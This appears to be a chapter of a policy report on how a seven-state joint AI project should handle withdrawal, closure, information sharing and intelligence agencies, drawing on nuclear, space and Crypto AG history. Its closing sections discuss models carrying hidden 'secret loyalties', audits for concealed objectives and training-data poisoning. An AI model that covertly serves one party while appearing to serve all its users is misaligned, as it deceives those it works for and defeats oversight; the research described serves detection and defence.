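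A departing state can't return what its engineers know about how the project trained its models, and this knowledge may save a rival more money than an ageing set of weights would. The treaty can delay its use by barring staff with the most sensitive knowledge from similar work for a year or two, on full pay. It should also keep the duties of secrecy and safe use in force after a state leaves. The departing state still has its share of the divided key, so the project should encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy the old copies.

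The host government needs separate exit rules because leaving could let it legally seize the model weights and equipment. It should be able to stop paying, but the site should stay under the treaty until the other sponsors have moved both out.

### Closing the project

The CERN Convention dissolves the laboratory if its membership falls below five, and lets the members agree to close it at any time. They would share any surplus in proportion to what they had paid. An AI project can sell its chips and divide the money in the same way, but it shouldn't give each member a copy of the model, since the copies would be harder to control than the project had been.

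The sponsors could destroy the weights or keep one encrypted copy for research, with the key divided among them. Destruction is safer if they closed the project because the model was dangerous, though they could never rule out a hidden copy. A stored copy would let investigators study what went wrong. The treaty should settle this before the first training run, while nobody knows which choice will favour whom.

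Closing the project would also free hundreds of people who know how to build such a model to work elsewhere, most likely for private laboratories or the host government. Keeping 500 of them on safety research for a year at 300,000 euros each would cost 150 million euros. The sponsors should set that money aside at the start, because a council that has just voted to close the project is unlikely to want to raise it.

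## Settling who may see what

A sponsor can't use its power to halt a training run well if another sponsor is withholding evidence of danger. The inspectors and evaluators would report to all seven governments at once, but important facts will also come from the host's ministries, national institutes' secret tests and the project's suppliers. The founders therefore have to agree in advance what each sponsor may see and who decides when somebody refuses to share.

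### Why partners withhold information

Security is the most common reason for secrecy and often a good one, because every additional person who reads a secret could leak it. If each of the seven sponsors has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given secret in a year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 13.2 per cent (1 − 0.98^7). But other governments can't judge whether a secret is dangerous without seeing it, so an official can also cite security to hide weaker reasons.

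Export controls can block sharing even when the host's leaders want it. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If state A had a similar law, an engineer from state D might need a licence to read code on a colleague's screen. Such rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, with easier terms for close allies. The Trump administration abandoned them in May, two days before companies had to comply.

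Companies working on the project will want to protect their methods. A technique that halves the cost of training is worth hundreds of millions of euros to a competitor, and a company may suspect that any government that learns the technique will pass it to a domestic rival.

Embarrassment is harder for a treaty to deal with, because nobody gives it as the reason for withholding information. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station.

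Sponsors may also fear that one partner will learn enough to do without the others. The host might use the shared work to build a better model of its own, and it might suspect the other six of planning to do the same.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

In 1941 British scientists had better evidence than the Americans that a uranium bomb would work, and their government responded coolly to American suggestions of a joint project. Within a year the United States had spent far more and overtaken Britain. In January 1943 American officials limited the exchange of information to what Britain could use during the war, partly because they suspected Britain of wanting an atomic industry afterwards.

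Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb, or pass information about it to anyone else, without the other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both decided to end it.

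Both agreements were secret. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the second one. Early in 1946 news broke that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and McMahon later said he would have acted differently if he had seen it.

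A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 that Britain would build a bomb alone, and it tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain might have wanted its own bomb in any case, but the American cut-off left it no other way to get one.

In an AI project, the host's parliament could pass a law that overrides a leader's promise. The rules on information should therefore be in the treaty that the parliament ratifies, and the host should amend its export and secrecy laws before the other sponsors make their first payment.

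### The F-35's software

Britain contributed about $2 billion to the development of the F-35 fighter, more than any other foreign partner. It wanted to be able to repair and upgrade its aircraft without asking Washington each time, so it sought access to the software's source code. American officials worried that the technology would leak.

In March 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology it needed. Two months later George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft, and in December Britain joined the next phase of the programme. But in 2009 an American official in the programme told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. Britain had to settle for a laboratory, shared with Australia, at an American air base in Florida. The laboratory's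 staff prepare the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats, but Britain still depends on the United States and the manufacturer for changes to the core software.

Both governments could say they had kept the 2006 promise of "operational sovereignty", because it did not specify any files. A promise of "full use" of an AI model would be just as vague. It could mean sending the model questions, training a version of it on a sponsor's own data, or holding the weights. The treaty should state which of these each sponsor gets.

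### Galileo's encrypted signal

Britain helped adopt the rules that later limited its access to Galileo's encrypted government signal, which is meant to keep working when an enemy jams ordinary signals. The EU passed these rules in 2011, while Britain was a member. They let non-member countries use the signal by agreement but restricted their part in its security-sensitive work.

As Britain prepared to leave the EU, the European Commission said that Britain could apply to use the signal like any other outside country. British ministers replied that their armed forces could not rely on the signal unless they could examine its security. The Commission worried that an outsider with such detailed knowledge could compromise the system for everyone else. In June 2018 Britain tried to delay the next satellite contracts, but the other members of the European Space Agency approved them.

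Britain then set aside 92 million pounds to design its own satellite navigation system, which it expected to cost 3 to 5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020. This time exclusion did not lead a state to build its own system, because the cost was high and Britain could still use the American GPS. A state excluded from an AI project is more likely to build its own model if it has trained engineers, enough chips and no comparable model to buy.

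### A leak and a hole on the space station

In September 2019 controllers noticed air escaping from the International Space Station through cracks in a Russian transfer tunnel that connects the Zvezda module to a port for cargo ships. NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, investigated together for years. In September 2024 a joint commission on the station's safety met in Moscow and still failed to agree on the cause or the risk, according to *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*, on the news site SpacePolicyOnline. Russian engineers blamed metal fatigue from small vibrations. NASA thought the cracks were "multi-causal", and *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years* lists mechanical stress, the metal's properties and environmental exposure among the causes NASA suspected.

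Bob Cabana, who led the American side of the commission, said the Russians believed the station was safe to operate, NASA believed it was unsafe, and neither could prove its case to the other. NASA protected its crew without waiting for agreement. Whenever cosmonauts open the tunnel, the crew closes a hatch between the Russian and American segments, and everyone stays on their own side.

A NASA official told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they were back less than three months later. On 5 June Roscosmos planned to cut a bracket in the tunnel to reach a suspected leak. NASA feared that this might weaken the structure and sent five of the seven crew members to shelter in a docked spacecraft. About two hours later Roscosmos postponed the repair. NASA said afterwards that the leak had grown to two pounds (about 0.9 kilograms) of air a day.

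Roscosmos and NASA described the same morning differently. Roscosmos reported two possible leaks, one already sealed, and said that "NASA astronauts" had moved to the spacecraft. It did not mention that a Russian cosmonaut was among them, as *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* points out. It also saw no threat to the crew, whereas NASA put the leak in its highest category of concern, according to Billings (2026) in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*.

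In August 2026 Dana Weigel, who runs NASA's programmes in low Earth orbit, said there had been no leaks since Roscosmos applied its patches. The headline of *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух* (Dexter, 2026) goes further than Weigel did and calls the problem finally solved. NASA had given similar good news in March. *Are the Russians no longer going to dock to its leaking Zvezda* (Zimmerman) relays a June report, based on two anonymous NASA officials, that Russia may also stop using the tunnel.

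Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, more plainly withheld what it knew about a hole in a docked Soyuz spacecraft. In August 2018 the crew traced a fall in air pressure to the hole, which was about two millimetres wide and appeared to have been drilled. They sealed it with epoxy, and cosmonauts collected samples from outside the spacecraft that December. In September 2019 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, said that his agency knew what had happened but would not reveal it. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said that Roscosmos had told him nothing.

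In 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS published an anonymous official's suggestion that an American astronaut had drilled the hole in the Soyuz. NASA rejected this. By then nobody could examine the hole again, because that part of the spacecraft had burned up in the atmosphere. An AI project would need a rule requiring staff to preserve the logs and a copy of the model after any incident, because both are easy to delete.

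### How the station's partners mark their data

Article 19 of the 1998 space station agreement requires each partner to transfer the technical data that both sides consider necessary for the receiving agency to do its job. Data for connecting the modules and keeping them safe should normally pass without restrictions.

An agency may mark other data it supplies as export-controlled, proprietary or classified. The mark specifies how the receiving agency may use the data, for instance only for its work on the station. The receiving agency may share the data with its contractors but needs written permission to give them to anyone else. The supplier can require a separate security agreement before transferring classified material. The receiving state must enforce these conditions and remains bound by them if it leaves the partnership. The supplier may mark detailed design and manufacturing data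 even when another partner needs them for safety.

These rules are sensible for partners who want to cooperate. Engineers can see from the label how to handle a document, and safety data get priority over other kinds. But a partner that wants to withhold data can deny that they are necessary, as Roscosmos could have done with its findings on the hole, or cite its national law, which the agreement lets it put first. No outside party has the power to settle such a dispute quickly.

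### Equal data at the test-ban organisation

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests gives every member the same right to monitoring data, whatever its wealth or technical ability. The treaty isn't in force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Its organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs a network of more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their readings to one data centre, and any member may have all the readings, raw or processed. The centre's staff locate and describe each event but leave it to governments to decide whether it was a nuclear test.

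A small state thus sees the same evidence as a great power without having to ask for it. A station's host can still switch it off. After a deadly accident involving radioactive material at a Russian weapons range in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending readings for days, and a Russian official said that sending them was voluntary. But everyone could see which stations' readings were missing.

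An AI project could copy this system for its computing logs and monitoring alarms. The project's computers would send them to all seven capitals at the same time, and any interruption longer than a few minutes would count as an incident. State G would also need help reading them, so the common budget should pay for a few analysts to work for any sponsor that asks.

Weights and training methods can't be open to all members in this way, because they are far more dangerous to share than seismic readings, which are no help in building a bomb.

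### Originator control

Allied governments usually exchange secrets under originator control, the rule that a state may not pass on information without the consent of the state that supplied it. Without this rule they would share less. If state B gives state A a warning from a secret source, B needs to know that A won't forward it to state G, where B thinks security is poor.

The rule can defeat oversight when supervisors' own reports contain shared secrets. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, tried to inspect an EU supervisory body's report on whether Europol, the EU's police agency, was following an agreement with the United States on tracking terrorists' money. Europol refused to show it to her because the American authorities would not consent, and she had to close the inquiry without seeing it.

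The difficulty grows with the number of contributors. Suppose a safety report for the example project draws on secrets from all seven sponsors, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to its circulation. The report then has a 48 per cent chance (0.9^7) of reaching everyone. A single refusal can also hold back material from the other six sponsors.

The project should therefore limit originator control to what a sponsor brings from outside, such as its own intelligence. The rule shouldn't cover anything that the project's staff, computers or evaluators produce with common money. A sponsor that supplies secret material for a report should at the same time write a version that all seven sponsors may read.

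### Trusted partners

States without a frontier developer already depend on what American companies and officials choose to let them see. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested strong American models with their anti-hacking filters off, but no treaty gives it the right to do so. Few other governments have an institute that a company would trust with such a test.

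The G7 discussed the problem at its summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. At a private lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea, that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum, and that the lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

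The word "trusted" leaves the important terms open. A government offered trusted status should ask who can withdraw it, how much notice they must give, and whether partners can test a model before release or only buy it afterwards.

A small state could still find such a scheme a better bargain than a joint project. Suppose one such state, G, values five years of access to a frontier model at 1 billion euros. Paying 500 million for guaranteed access through a joint project would leave it 500 million better off. Equally good free access under the scheme would leave it even better off, unless it expected interruptions to destroy more than half of the value. But a foreign government is most likely to cut off access during a crisis, when G would need the model most. G would also have no vote on how the model was built, so the scheme would do little for a state whose main worry is safety.

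### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Events in the first week of December 2026 illustrated how dangerous knowledge spreads among allies. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the United States government first.

On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American secrets, urged the operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. It also told them to remove several methods it doesn't approve for government use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

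A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". This looks like originator control, since the British agency could confirm the danger but left the Americans to explain it.

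The companies made their own announcement on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) described consulting closely with the American government on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public can't work out how long American officials knew before their allies did.

There were good reasons for starting with a small group. A software update can't repair a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, and replacing the encryption in banks and government networks takes years. A published method would help attackers long before most defenders had replaced theirs. The companies also had an obvious agency to call in their own country.

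The arrangement is less comfortable for other governments. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own in the first half of 2027. The gap may be reasonable, since two companies can move faster than a country, but a government can't judge that without knowing which algorithms are weak and how weak they are. A sponsor without Britain's close intelligence partnership with the United States might have learned of the danger from the newspapers.

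If the example project's model made such a discovery, the sponsors would own the discovery and bear the risk. The host's agencies should have no right to hear of it first, partly because they might want to use it for spying.

### Who sees what in the example project

The disclosure rules should differ by type of information, because a leaked incident report does far less damage than leaked weights. Disputes would go to a panel of five people with security clearance, each from a different sponsor state. Three would hear each case, none of them from the state that requested the information or the state that refused to share it.

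| Information | Who sees it | How soon | Who rules on a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inspectors and evaluators, on the project's computers; no government gets a readable copy | Inspectors at any time; evaluators when a test begins | The panel, within 24 hours |
| Training methods | Inspectors and evaluators in full; three cleared specialists from each sponsor, in a guarded reading room | Inspectors and evaluators at once; specialists within 30 days | The panel, within 14 days |
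| Test results | All seven sponsors | The day the evaluators report | Nobody may refuse; the chief inspector may remove dangerous instructions |
| Incidents | All seven duty officers and the inspectors | A call within 1 hour, a written notice within 24 | Nobody may refuse; the same exception applies |
| Software flaws the model discovers | The software's maker in full; all seven cybersecurity agencies get a warning and protective steps | Maker and warning within 24 hours; full details to the agencies after a repair, or after 90 days | The panel, within 48 hours, for the details only |

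The treaty should also specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. The specialists should not see training methods until the panel rules, since a leak could not be undone. Access for tests and inspections should go ahead without a ruling, because a delay might let somebody change the evidence.

Suppose that on 1 March the model finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals in all seven states use for patients' records. By 2 March the software's maker has the full details, and the seven agencies know which product is affected and which function to switch off. State A suspects an official in G of selling secrets and objects to giving G the full details. The panel can delay their release to G, but G's hospitals already have the warning. If the panel doesn't delay them, G's agency gets them when the repair is ready, or on 30 May at the latest.

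This rule would work poorly for a weakness in cryptography, because no repair will be ready in 90 days. The panel could extend the deadline for the details, but the warning would still have to identify what the agencies need to replace. Naming an algorithm gives attackers a hint about where to search, which may be all they need to find the weakness if they have AI models that can do mathematics. The agencies could hide the weak algorithm in a longer list of methods to retire. This would add the cost of unnecessary replacements, but all seven could start at the same time.

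Sponsors will fight most over access to training methods. If each of the seven states sends three specialists, 21 people will see the methods, and some will go home knowing how to build a rival model. If the sponsors shut the specialists out, however, only the host's engineers will fully understand what everyone has paid for. Like Britain with the F-35, the other six states would be able to use the product but not change it. One compromise is to let the specialists read the methods but not copy them, which slows the spread of knowledge without preventing it.

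### Safety findings that no sponsor may withhold

The "nobody may refuse" rule should cover every safety finding, including those made by a sponsor's own institute or ministry. A safety finding is any evidence that the model could cause serious harm, evade its controls or be stolen. The inspectors would decide doubtful cases and would have to lean towards disclosure.

The case for this rule is that every sponsor bears the danger, whatever it pays. Delegates who approve a training run without knowing of a failed test also haven't really consented to the risk, which makes the council's votes meaningless. States have accepted a similar duty before, in a convention adopted five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could spread harmful radiation across borders. Governments were not willing to extend this duty to accidents with nuclear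 weapons, so the convention leaves notification of those to each state's discretion.

Leaking the fact that a danger exists does much less damage than leaking dangerous instructions, so the objection security officials would raise, that seven governments can't keep a secret, applies mainly to the instructions. Suppose that leaked instructions for making the model produce a weapon would cause 1 billion euros of damage, and a leaked statement that it can do so would cause 20 million. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, giving everything to seven governments has an expected cost of about 132 million euros a year. If only the inspectorate holds the instructions and all seven governments get the statement, the expected cost is about 23 million. Withholding the statement from every government but the host would save only about 2 million more.

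A harder problem is that a duty to share evidence could lead institutes to produce less of it. State B's institute, for example, might stop running a biological weapons test based on secret intelligence if it had to reveal the questions. It should therefore be allowed to keep the questions secret and report only the result, the severity of the danger, and its confidence in the finding. But without the questions, the other sponsors can't check the result.

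The treaty could let such evidence count only in favour of caution. A result from B's secret test could help to stop a run, under the usual limits on halts, but it could help to show that the model was safe only if the inspectors had seen the questions. B could abuse this rule by inventing a failure, but the limits on halts would keep the delay short.

Some findings can't be described precisely without also explaining how to exploit them. If anyone can remove a safeguard by typing a particular sentence, for example, a report that includes the sentence would let its readers do so. The inspectors would then tell the sponsors which safeguard had failed and how bad the consequences could be, but share the sentence only with the engineers who have to fix the fault. A sponsor suspended for theft should get even less information, but it should still receive warnings of any danger to its own people.

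No rule will make a government reveal something it thinks nobody will discover, but the treaty can at least penalize concealment. Any permission the council gave while a sponsor was hiding a relevant finding should lapse as soon as the finding comes to light. That sponsor should pay for the resulting idle time and lose its vote on whether the work may resume.

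## Setting the role of intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies hold many of their governments' most important secrets, but the project will need the agencies' protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without a government's help, a developer may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. The sponsors therefore can't simply keep the agencies out, but they can decide which jobs an agency may do and on what terms.

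| Role | Permitted? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the project from theft | Yes | The project's own security office controls the networks inside the site |
| Vetting staff | Yes | Each state vets its own nationals to a common standard; the security office decides who sees what |
| Supplying knowledge of rival projects | Yes | The inspectorate checks it before the council relies on it |
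| Testing dangerous capabilities | Yes | All seven sponsors get the results |
| Using the system | For defensive work only | On the project's computers, with logs that inspectors can read |
| Secretly steering the project, or spying on it or through it | No | The other sponsors may suspend the state responsible |

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, uses gas centrifuges to concentrate the form of uranium that fuels reactors and, at higher purity, bombs. Under the founding treaty, a joint committee of the three governments had to approve anyone from a fourth country before that person saw confidential information. Each government enforced the security rules on its own territory.

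In May 1972, FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, hired the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes confusion over his clearance that let him work on secret documents. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, carried a writing pad in the production area, and took documents home to translate with his wife's help.

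Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan and twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975, according to the Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). Khan lost his access to centrifuge work that year, left for Pakistan in December and never returned to his job. In September 1976 Veerman repeated his suspicions to the parent company's managers, with an officer of the Dutch security service in the room. In 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret equipment, and by his account a director suggested burning it.

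FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, citing a shortage of work. In 1986 the Dutch ombudsman found that the dismissal was not directly linked to what he had told the security service, but the country's whistleblower authority later concluded that it probably was connected to his warnings.

The Dutch government did not tell its partners until 1979, after newspapers began reporting the story. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told parliament that the Dutch had never sought the joint committee's consent for Khan, had not reported his departure, and had reported the breach only long afterwards. Britain had received "no satisfactory explanation", according to Hansard (1979), the parliamentary record.

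In 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more, Dawn reports. According to Expatica, Lubbers said the Dutch had held back for the same reason in 1986. The justice minister denied that the files showed any American influence. According to an opposition member's complaint in the Dutch House of Representatives in 2006, the minister disclosed months later that the criminal file on Khan had disappeared. Lubbers's claim is unproven, but it describes a real conflict of interest, because an agency may prefer to watch a thief whom the owners want to stop.

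A Dutch working group concluded in 1979 that Pakistan had probably obtained sensitive knowledge through Khan and saved considerable time. Kernenergie in Nederland, a chronology of Dutch nuclear power, says the government gave parliament a censored version of the group's report that left out one advanced centrifuge design. The original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), did not become public until December 2005. By then Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and Khan's network had sold nuclear know-how to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

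### What Urenco changed

The joint committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle and that the partners had to apply them better. It strengthened its monitoring, and the security authorities of all three countries agreed to send it regular reports. Urenco's owners later limited what new partners could learn. When France bought centrifuges for a new plant in the 2000s, it received them as "black boxes" that its engineers could run but not examine.

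Only the Dutch could see that the rules were being broken, and they had reason to be embarrassed about it. In a joint AI project, the inspectorate should therefore have its own live record of who opens the weights, so that it doesn't depend on the host to report a breach.

Vetting would not have been enough to stop Khan. *Part 1* finds no sign in the British file that he took the job in order to steal, and suggests that India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind. Nobody reviewed his case afterwards. Even repeated vetting makes many mistakes when spies are rare. Suppose the example project has 1,000 staff, two of them spies, and a check that catches 80 per cent of spies but also flags 5 per cent of honest people. The check would flag about 50 honest employees and, on average, 1.6 spies, so about 3 per cent of those flagged would be spies. The project couldn't fairly dismiss them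 all, and the check would still miss one spy in five. Limiting what any one person can copy protects the project better.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, and governments lent it most of its inspectors. Iraq often learned where the inspectors were going and moved material before they arrived.

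In February 1996 an UNSCOM unit began eavesdropping on the Iraqis who were hiding the weapons programmes, according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, had persuaded Israel's intelligence service to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, thought the eavesdropping was becoming too dangerous, and his staff had more recordings than they could handle. In 1998 the United States took over much of the work.

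For nearly three years the United States intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of the Iraqi forces that hid the weapons, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed, according to a Washington Post article reposted by Klevnas. The same forces guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. American officials gave Butler and his American deputy the parts about weapons and kept the rest. According to the Arms Control Association, the officials argued that UN resolutions called on states to help UNSCOM and that Iraq was to blame for giving the same forces both jobs.

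A separate operation had no such defence. American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and ran for UNSCOM, to intercept Iraqi military communications. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes press reports that they did this without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes outside its mandate. An American spokesman told CBS News that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had not been used for regime change, but this denial did not cover intelligence gathered for other purposes.

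The first reports of spying appeared in January 1999. Butler denied that his inspectors were spies, but the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, thought the evidence convincing, according to press extracts collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy. A Federation of American Scientists article (1999) argues that the revelations ended UNSCOM, though it notes that press accounts differed on which agencies had done what.

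That verdict is too strong, because Iraq had stopped cooperating months earlier and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. But the revelations made it much harder to send them back, since Iraq had been calling them spies for years and now had evidence. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, as the Washington Institute describes. Its inspectors were UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002. In the meantime, foreign governments relied more on defectors, some of whom were lying.

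### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. The company then sold strong machines to some customers and weak ones to others, whose messages the two agencies could read.

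The fullest official account of what Switzerland knew is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the GPDel, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services. The committee heard dozens of witnesses and found the most important files in a former military bunker.

In 1977 Crypto's former head of research revealed the company's owners to the Swiss federal police and told them that it was deliberately weakening machines for export. Army specialists didn't get hold of a suitable foreign machine until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor refute the charge, although the machine's circuits did not match its user manual.

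Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. The BND allegedly paid a million dollars for his release, and the affair was one reason it left the operation in 1993, according to an expert quoted in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. Crypto then dismissed Bühler, and the press reported his story. The federal police questioned him and 20 other people in 1994 but could trace the company's ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein.

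Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto, but it told the police that it had no evidence of this. Meanwhile it was collecting details of the company's weak encryption machines so that it could read other countries' messages itself, which it later did with American consent. Only the service's head and one or two colleagues knew. In 2017 the director of its successor agency was told how this had been possible but refused to accept a written note about it. No defence minister learned of the operation until 2019.

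The GPDel found that the collaboration with the Americans was lawful and produced useful intelligence. But it said the service had no right to put its own interests above a police investigation, and that ministers should have made that choice. Because the two countries' services had acted by agreement, Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did. The committee recommended that the defence ministry inform the whole cabinet whenever the service and a foreign partner involve a Swiss company in their work.

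The Swiss committee also wanted the government to buy encryption only from domestic suppliers whose work the government could check. The ability to check matters more than the supplier's nationality. The committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who had specialists able to examine them. But Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes how another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to federal agencies and even to the intelligence services.

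### How the IAEA uses tips

The International Atomic Energy Agency also depends on governments' intelligence, but it investigates a tip before drawing conclusions. When a state supplies a document or an image, the agency's staff check whether it is genuine and compare it with the suspected country's declarations, trade records and commercial satellite pictures. They then ask the country for an explanation and, if necessary, for permission to visit and take samples. The agency reports its conclusions to its member states but is supposed to protect the inspected country's confidential data.

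This process can expose a bad tip. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff soon found crude errors in them, and on 7 March the director-general told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The invasion of Iraq still began 13 days later. Checking can also support a good tip. In 2018 Israel accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles, which Iran never credibly explained.

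The IAEA can't make governments promptly share what they know. The United States waited until April 2008 to give it evidence of a secret reactor in Syria, seven months after Israel had bombed the building and long after Syria had cleared the site. Careful checking also doesn't protect the agency from accusations of bias. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites, and accused the IAEA's head of having enabled the attacks.

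A joint AI project will need to check intelligence about rival laboratories, because a report that a rival is ahead is a strong argument for skipping a safety test. In the late 1950s, some American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

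Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division that would track adversaries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. In a project with seven owners, this division should belong to the inspectorate. It should record who supplied each claim and what independent evidence supports it. An unconfirmed claim could justify tightening security immediately, but should never justify opening a hold point early.

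### Agencies in AI testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the science ministry, which gives it some distance from the intelligence agencies. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. These partners know which weapons questions are dangerous and how real attackers behave.

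Agencies can share that knowledge without handing over their secrets. In 2025 the American agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, and the two developed software that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, because the standard for a worrying conversation is partly secret.

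The danger is that an agency learns from a test what a model could do for it. If state B's evaluators found that the example project's model was exceptionally good at breaking into telephone networks, their colleagues in B's signals agency would want to know before anyone else. The American testing centre has a similar mixture of duties, since its 2025 mandate includes testing domestic models, assessing foreign competitors and working with the intelligence services. That mixture may suit one government, but in a shared project it is another reason to send every result to all seven sponsors at once. Evaluators should also spend at least a year away from the project before joining an agency's hacking unit, and members of such a unit should spend at least a year away from it before becoming evaluators.

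### A loyalty hidden in the model

An agency could secretly rig a shared model, as the CIA and BND did with cipher machines. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of "secret loyalties", in which a model appears to serve all its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. A model loyal to one sponsor might give the others slightly worse advice in trade talks or leave weaknesses in the software it writes for them. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has done this to a frontier model.

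Ordinary testing could easily miss tampering with the model, because the model might behave normally in every situation the testers thought of. Swiss specialists had a suspect Crypto AG machine to examine and still couldn't decide whether someone had tampered with it.

Deeper access to a model helps auditors find hidden aims. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and it had been hidden by researchers rather than a professional intelligence service.

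Other research in 2025, by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model hardly grew with the model's size. The researchers tested only a simple, harmless fault, so a complex loyalty may be much harder to create. Still, the sheer quantity of training data does not protect a frontier model against tampering.

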